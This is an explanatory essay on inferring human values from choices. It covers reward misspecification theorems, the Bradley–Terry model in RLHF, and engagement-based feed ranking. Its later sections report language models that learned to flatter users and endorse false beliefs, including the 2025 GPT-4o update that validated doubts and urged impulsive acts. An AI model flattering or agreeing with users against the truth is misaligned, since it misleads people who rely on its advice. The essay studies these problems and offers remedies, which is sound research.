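Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between cake, fruit and nothing, and no choice affects later ones. Shaping can then only add the same constant to all three rewards, so the first step is to subtract their average. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table compares other reward functions with this one.

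| Cake, fruit, nothing | After standardising | Ordinary distance from (2, 1, 0) | STARC distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10, 0) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 20.1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | 2.8 | 1 |

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also show that worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. Any other measure with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

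Using this measure, they show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is sure to infer a reward function within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person acts like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within ε of the person's own. The person's mistakes must amount to having a slightly wrong goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption about people who demonstrate a task, and finds that the inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own slightly mistaken goal would. Someone who slightly overrates the value of finishing a paper early would meet this condition. A procrastinator might not, because the only reward function that makes a Boltzmann-rational agent wait until the last day may be very different from their own.

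### Small changes in behaviour

A model that always predicts nearly the right behaviour can still lead an observer to infer the wrong values. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model, the observer could confuse reward functions with nearly opposite rankings, however small the permitted difference in behaviour. A model is continuous if a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

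An example with a weak preference shows why. With β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. The STARC distance between their preferences is 1, the maximum, but a bias that shifts choices by half a percentage point would make one person look like the other. Even with no bias, the observer would need about 160,000 choices to be reasonably confident which drink a person prefers.

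Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because values of 10.005 for tea and 9.995 for coffee cause the same problem. Assuming that the gap between the options isn't tiny would help. In a longer paper that combines their results, Skalse and Abate accept that their counterexample is close to a reward function of zero everywhere, and that assumptions about the person could exclude the counterexample. Very strong preferences can also cause problems. Two people who value three options at 100, 50 and 0 and at 100, 0 and 50 will both pick the first option practically every time, although the STARC distance between their reward functions is 0.5.

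STARC measures regret as a share of what is at stake for the person, so it treats mistaking someone who slightly prefers tea for someone who slightly prefers coffee as the worst possible error. Such an error can matter, because choices close to 50–50 don't prove that little is at stake. A patient choosing between two treatments may care a great deal and still choose almost at random because the leaflets are confusing. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell this patient from the tea drinker by their choices.

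### A slightly wrong discount factor

The results on discounting are more troubling, because they also apply to people with strong preferences. Let R₀ be a reward function that fits a person's behaviour when the observer assumes a discount factor γ. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, so R₀ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) fits equally well. Now suppose that someone uses this shaped reward function with a different discount factor, γ′. It can be rewritten as:

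R₀ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = R₀ + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) + [ γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

The part in square brackets is potential shaping for γ′, so it doesn't affect decisions. The remaining term, (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), works like a bonus for reaching states with a high potential. If γ is 0.99, γ′ is 0.98 and the potentials go up to 1,000, the bonus can reach 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 at each step. If the rewards in R₀ are no larger than 1, an assistant that maximised the total would mostly pursue the bonus.

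Making the error in the discount factor smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials can be as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, none of the three standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. They describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or roughly unrelated. By their own formula, though, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large enough to swap fruit and nothing in the snack example.

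The person who exercises before going to the café shows how strange the rewards may have to be for a small error in the discount factor to change the best choice. With γ = 0.9, the gym was worth 3 and the café 5, by either route. The same behaviour fits someone for whom the gym is worth −267, the café after the gym 305, and the café without the gym 5. For this person, the gym route is worth −267 + 0.9 × 305 = 7.5, as before. But if the discount factor is really 0.89, the gym route is worth only 4.45, and they should go straight to the café, which is worth 5. Under the original rewards, the gym route would still be ahead by 2.45.

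Skalse and Abate show that a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour is not enough by itself to prevent such errors. Two people with these different rewards behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9, so any rule will give the same answer for both, and that answer must be badly wrong about at least one of them if it is then used at 0.89. Few people would accept so much misery for a better coffee, so an observer might reasonably exclude such values. The observer would have to exclude them both as true values and as possible inferences, because an observer who assumes only that the person has ordinary values could still infer the extraordinary ones. Excluding them in both ways might prevent the error, but it requires knowing in advance which values are too strange for anyone to have.

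The mistake can also stay hidden when an assistant is tested in the environment where the observer collected the data. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the assistant plans with the observer's wrong discount factor, the two errors cancel. The observer chose a reward function that makes the person's most likely actions the best ones, and a Boltzmann-rational person's most likely actions are the best ones for them. The assistant may start choosing worse actions only when someone corrects its discount factor or moves it to an environment with different delays.

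Any error in the transition probabilities, however small, causes the same difficulty through redistribution. A bus passenger might value being on time at 501 and being late at −499. The ride is then worth 1 on average if the bus is on time 50% of the time, but 11 if it is on time 51% of the time.

Skalse and Abate find the result for discounting more surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. An error of 0.01 is modest for this field. In the study of mobile phone users, the estimated weekly factor was almost 0.1 below the usual assumption.

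### A case where better models give better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. They consider an observer who knows the form of the reward function but not one or more numbers in it, written θ. The observer infers θ by choosing the value that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model.

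Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns actions that vary continuously, like the position of a dial. Given any set of recorded actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but is unusually likely to choose those actions. Suppose someone wants the dial near 0 but is unusually likely to choose settings in a narrow interval close to 1, and the observer's only record falls in that interval. The observer will infer that they want the dial near 1. Making the interval narrow enough makes the difference between the model and the person as small as desired, while the squared error in θ stays above half of its largest possible value. If θ can range widely, the error can be arbitrarily large.

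They consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to match the data that the observer happens to collect. Their main theorem instead concerns the error averaged over all the data that a person might produce. It measures the error in the model by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the person's actions are in reality than the model predicts. If a constant c > 0 satisfies the condition explained below, then:

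expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence in the states the person visits)

The condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the logarithm of the action's probability falls at least as fast as a parabola whose steepness is set by c. Hong and colleagues explain that, under this condition, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again. For example, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose it over vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back to vanilla.

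The bound follows from this shape. If the model is nearly right, the true θ fits the person's behaviour almost as well as any other value. Since the fit worsens quickly away from the inferred θ, the true θ must be close to it. With unlimited data, this argument requires only that the observer's own model be log-concave, which the observer can check without knowing how the person really behaves. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's behaviour is log-concave.

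For example, suppose an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and watches someone choose between two snacks, one worth θ to them and the other worth 0. If the model always puts the chance of choosing the first snack between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is about 22. If the person values the snacks equally but picks the first one 73% of the time because of its packaging, the observer infers θ = 1, so the squared error is 1. The KL divergence is 0.11, so the bound on the squared error is about 2.4. If the packaging has less effect and they pick the first snack 55% of the time, the observer infers θ = 0.2, the squared error is 0.04, and the bound is about 0.11.

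The bound can also be too loose to use. If the model allows probabilities up to 99%, the multiplier rises to about 200. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the KL divergence, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With two actions and rewards no larger than 1, their formula gives 4 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 200 for discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99. If the reward function has one unknown number between −1 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 4, so a bound of 200 is no use to the observer. For discount factors of 0.49 and 0.50, the KL bound is about 0.16. The bound is therefore much more useful for short-term decisions than for long-term ones.

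### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the theorem's bound holds for natural biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past pools of lava or settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, which was 3. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the KL divergence.

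They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the unknown was the pad's horizontal position. They simulated some players who misjudged the effect of the engines and others who were still learning the game.

For a test with real people, the researchers collected games from 10 players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer started with a model of near-optimal play, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation of the real players. As the imitation's share increased, the observer's estimate of the landing pad's position improved. Small errors in the model never caused a very large error in the estimate.

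This is encouraging but limited evidence that ordinary human mistakes aren't adversarial. Each experiment had only one unknown number, and the researchers combined the 10 players into a single policy. Mixing in the true behaviour also makes every kind of error shrink together, whereas psychologists improving a real model would be more likely to correct one bias at a time. If someone is both overoptimistic about a project and inclined to put it off, the two biases may partly cancel, and an observer who accounts for only one could end up with a worse estimate of the person's values. The theorem allows this, because the error can rise while staying below the bound.

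### Why the theorems don't conflict

The two groups use different measures and consider different sets of possible values:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | Any reward function, in their main results | Numbers in a reward function of known form |
| Error in values | Change in the ranking of policies | Squared distance between the numbers |
| Error in the model | Any change in the policy up to a set size, or a wrong discount factor or transition model | Average KL divergence in the states the person visits |
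| Guarantee sought | For every possible person | On average over the data, if the conditions hold |

Skalse and Abate object to three of Hong and colleagues' choices. The first is measuring error by squared distance, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies very differently. The second is assuming that only one value of θ fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. The third is assuming strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate consider an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

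The objection to squared distance matters less in the experiments than in general. An observer who places the landing pad at 0.35 when it is at 0.30 is close by any reasonable measure. The objection is much stronger for a reward function with thousands of entries. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist. They chose not to measure performance because some test environments magnify small differences in rewards, so no bound would hold unless it were known where an assistant would act.

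The assumption of a unique answer matters most. If an observer allows every reward function, shaping changes the rewards without changing the probability of any action, so the logarithm of that probability is flat in some directions and can't fall like a parabola. Hong and colleagues' conditions therefore rule out the shaping that Skalse and Abate use to build their discounting example. The error in that example, where a person values coffee at 305, can affect an observer who is trying to learn everything that a person cares about, but not one who knows that only the position of a landing pad is unknown.

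Log-concavity can fail even with one unknown. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone seen going up could have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model could switch the observer's estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

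### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

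Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person picked the best of the routes they considered, and a robot inferred the person's values while assuming a different set of routes. The study measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set. Regret could be negative, because a mistaken assumption sometimes led the robot to a better answer by luck. The table gives the average regret for each kind of mistake.

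| Routes the robot assumed | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret across the first two kinds of mistake is therefore zero when each arrangement is equally likely.

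In the last row, by contrast, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person considers only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options omits the worse route and includes several shorter routes with less lava. Since the person took the worst route on that list, the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys. The largest regret was 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

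The median regret was zero in every row, since most mistakes about the options didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. But the worst of the 24 cases behind the last row accounted for half of their total regret, a problem the median doesn't show.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options when it is unsure which ones a person considered, since the worst results came from sets with options missing. That advice has limits, because a robot whose list is too long misreads the peanut shopper. The shopper noticed only one bag, which could easily be the worst on the robot's list. Freedman and colleagues also chose most of their sets at random, and they recognise that real people overlook options for particular reasons. When they simulated people who considered only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.666.

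### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about guarantees, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail their test. As they acknowledge, this is true even if an observer who used the model would be nearly right about most people. They suggest limiting the test to a set of likely reward functions. If the model passed on that set, and the observer inferred only reward functions from within it, the probability of a good inference would be at least the probability that the person's values belong to the set. Applying this to human values would require finding out which reward functions belong in the set.

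Hong and colleagues show that the typical error can be small when there are few unknowns and the mistakes are natural. But typical errors aren't always small, even in simulations. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality could leave an observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour. So neither the theorems nor the simulations show how often an observer of real people would make a serious mistake.

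An experiment could measure the error a wrong rationality model causes by paying participants according to a reward function that the researchers chose. The function would have several parts to infer, and the tasks would be long enough for people to procrastinate, overlook options and misjudge risks. An observer who didn't know the reward function would infer it from the participants' behaviour, using increasingly accurate models of their rationality. An assistant would then act on each inferred function in a different environment, and the researchers would record how much of the available payment it lost for each participant. They could repeat the analysis with a slightly wrong discount factor. Participants might also care about winning or avoiding boredom, so the payments would have to be large enough to outweigh such motives.

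If the largest losses shrank along with the average as the model improved, Hong and colleagues' optimism would be justified for tasks of that kind. If the average fell but a few participants still lost nearly everything, better models would not be enough. Occasional bad results could be acceptable in a route planner, but not in an assistant that made irreversible medical or financial decisions. Detecting rare failures would also take many participants. If none of 10 participants suffered a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as one in four. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 participants with no serious losses.

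## Fixed rationality models in language-model training and recommender systems

Technology companies already infer what people want from their choices, on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. Developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers. Social media companies rank posts by how likely each user is to click on them, watch them or reply. Both practices rely on a rationality model, usually a simple one that treats every choice of a given kind as equally good evidence.

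### The Bradley–Terry model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number, and then train the language model to write answers with high numbers. To turn choices into numbers, they usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

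P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. This is Boltzmann rationality with only two options, which follows from dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β r(A)). Only the difference in reward matters. With β = 1, raters pick A 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

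As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues noted in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless if β never varies, but a tired rater comparing two medical answers is probably less reliable than an alert one comparing two jokes. The model also treats all raters' mistakes as random.

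### How a slight taste for flattery becomes a value

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one opens by praising the user, and they pick the flattering answer 55% of the time. With β = 1, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

The raters could have produced that 55% in at least three ways. They may all slightly prefer answers that flatter them. Perhaps 55% of them love flattery and 45% hate it. Or they may all prefer plain answers when they think about it, but flattery sways some of them when they have thirty seconds to decide. The Bradley–Terry model represents all three cases as a small, shared preference for flattery.

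Training can then turn the small liking into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, which maximises reward but penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k · r) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k measures how hard training pushes towards reward. If the original model flatters half the time, a reward of 0.2 for flattery has the following effect:

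| Strength of training, k | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A model that flatters 98% of the time may be fine if everyone mildly likes praise, but it will annoy nearly half of its users if 45% of people hate praise.

Checking that raters agree with each other is a poor safeguard against biases they share. One such bias favours answers that flatter and agree, a tendency usually called *sycophancy* in models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may all lean the same way, and that standard agreement checks won't remove the resulting bias. Majority voting can even make it worse. If five raters each independently pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, the majority picks it 59% of the time, and the fitted reward for flattery almost doubles, to 0.38.

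A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when users state a false belief and raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing with the user earns a higher average reward than correcting them if and only if the average log-odds of choosing agreement is positive. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. The log-odds are 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and −2.9 in the tenth. The average is about −0.1, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

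Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement with the user more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. So RLHF can reduce flattery where the reward model scores corrections higher.

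They also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from making such agreement more common. To apply it, developers have to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia, but much harder when a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

### Estimating β instead of assuming it

Ghosal and colleagues had tried a more general remedy by estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. They simulated people who taught a robot by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping the robot partway. The robot first received feedback about goals it already knew, which showed how noisy each kind of feedback was. It then used the fitted β to infer an unknown goal. When people were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true β.

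Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips and picks an option worth 2 less to them than the alternative. Under their true reward function, the probability of this choice is 12% if β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if β = 5. A robot that assumes β = 5 may therefore nearly rule out the person's real goal after one slip, whereas assuming too low a β mostly keeps it uncertain for longer.

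Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. The robot learned more from short-sighted people and from people who judged a route by its best moment, but no more from optimists. Even where fitting helped, a robot with the correct model of the bias often did much better. In a study with seven real people, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, which participants gave using slippery controls. It made little difference to what the robot learned from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

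This supports using a crude model with a measured noise level when nothing better is available. But such a model gives all comparisons the same β, which only rescales the rewards, so it would not help with flattery.

### Letting β depend on the choice

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

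β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets the level of suspicion beyond which β falls, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05.

One of their examples comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. A rater who makes this mistake has a low β, and one who avoids it keeps a high β. When the researchers based β only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, the benefit disappeared.

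They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One had 205 questions, and the other, called CogBias, had about 29,000. No human raters took part. The researchers simulated them by marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. They then trained a reward model and a language model on these labels and counted how often the language model gave the correct answer:

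| Training | Correct answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | about 1.7% |
| β that varies with suspected bias | 67.6% |

On the smaller set, the model trained with a varying β was right 49% of the time, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β, but the test set had only 21 questions. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a β of 1.

To see where the improvement comes from, suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. If β is 1 for every choice, the fitted reward is higher for the biased answer by log 3, or about 1.1. If β is 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the fitted reward is higher for the correct answer by about 2.5.

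At that gap, the formula gives a 91% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 47% chance of choosing the biased one. These add up to more than 100% because β depends on which answer the rater picked. The method therefore weights evidence rather than modelling how raters choose. The weights come from the judge, so the method depends on what the judge counts as a bias. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time.

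This is a good way to stop a model from learning errors that people already know how to recognise. It is less useful for a choice between a comforting answer and a blunt one, where people may not agree on what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. However, experiments have also shown that people put a higher price on a mug when they own it, without showing whether the mistake is in the price they give as owners or the one they give as non-owners.

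A robot can also ask people to focus on one feature of a task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use a separate β for each feature. For example, a robot that carries coffee and is unsure how close it may come to people asks its user to compare two paths by that distance alone. It then sets β to 0 for every other feature. In a user study, telling people which feature to consider helped the robot learn what they wanted. Using β to describe what the robot asked someone to consider is easier to defend than using it to judge their choice.

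### Flattery learned from users' approval

The best-known case of a language model learning to flatter is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company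 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The users' reactions favoured the new model, while the testers' impressions and OpenAI's written principles counted against it. When OpenAI withdrew the model, it gave its principles priority over the users' approval, a normative assumption that more ratings could not have supplied.

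More recent measurements suggest that raters favour agreement, but only modestly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. Anthropic collected the first set from paid raters, the second came from visitors to a public website, and the third came from raters in five countries.

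| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether a reward model learns to endorse such claims may therefore depend on whom a company asks and how it words the question. The comparisons don't hold other qualities constant, so some raters may have picked the more agreeable answer because it was clearer.

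Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small language model with judges that rewarded them. Models trained this way agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges rewarded the opposite values. The gap grew steadily during training. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

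Giving a language model more information about a user can make it flatter them more. A profile that could help an assistant work out what someone values can also help it guess what they would like to hear. In one study, researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question and tested 14 language models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

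### Engagement and stated preferences

In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts in users' feeds by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. Ranking posts this way assumes that engagement is a sign that the user wants to see the post.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what 806 users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top ten posts in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked posts differed from the recent ones.

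| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| The same, for political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which would mean they preferred it if time spent were the measure of preference. But when asked, users said they liked it only slightly better overall and liked its political posts less.

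The researchers also built a feed from the ten posts each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. The share of posts attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Each feed drew on only about 20 posts, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed.

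In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the same platform, now called X. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them.

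Replies seem to explain much of the mismatch. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but that people often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common kinds of engagement. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that angry replies had been causing people to see more such content. He said that giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight had since reduced this by an order of magnitude.

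Estimating a separate β for replies, as Ghosal and colleagues did for kinds of feedback, would fix only part of this problem. With a β near 0, the system would ignore replies. If people mostly reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen, β should be negative, so that a reply counts against showing more posts like it. But some people enjoy an argument, and for them β should be positive. An observer who sees only the replies can't tell these two groups apart, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing a set of values from its negative.

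Alternative rankings can differ greatly from existing ones. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose how much weight their feed should give to each value. The resulting rankings agreed with the engagement ranking on about 53% of pairs of posts on average, compared with the 50% expected for two unrelated rankings. Northwestern University (2026) reports that, in a randomised experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, a chronological feed and a more diverse one exposed people to less contentious content than an engagement-based feed did, and still gave them a positive experience.

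All this is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences diverge, but it doesn't establish which of them reflects what people value. Someone who says they want less politics and then reads about it for an hour may lack self-control, or may care about politics and be embarrassed to admit it. Stated preferences can also concern other people. Someone might sincerely want a feed full of serious journalism to exist but not want to read it after work. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would prioritise, and that their answers partly reflected what they thought others should see.

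A longer experiment could narrow down the explanations. Researchers could give people each kind of feed for a month, show them a record of how they spent their time, and let them choose which feed to keep. If most people kept the one based on their stated preferences and were still glad six months later, it would be hard to dismiss those preferences as only an attempt to sound respectable. If they drifted back to the engagement feed, they might have discovered that they liked it or simply given in to it.

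### When a crude model is good enough

Companies could reply that they don't need a complete account of anyone's values. A reward model for coding help only has to rank working code above broken code, and raters can usually tell the difference. Skalse and Abate's results partly support this reply, because a Boltzmann model still finds the best option when a person's most likely choice is the best one. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company can use that information without knowing the user's wider values.

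A bias towards flattery changes which answer ranks first only when it outweighs the other differences between the answers. Suppose raters would pick working code over broken code 90% of the time, which puts working code ahead by log 9, or about 2.2. A reward of 0.2 for flattery won't change that order. But if someone asks for advice about leaving their job, and the honest answer is ahead of the flattering one by only 0.1 on everything else, the same 0.2 puts the flattering answer first.

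So the reply works for a narrow task, but a general-purpose assistant is rarely limited to one. OpenAI admits that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been the company's main focus. Narrow tasks also tend to allow an independent check, such as running the code or measuring when drivers arrive. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users who enjoyed the flattery would have improved all three.
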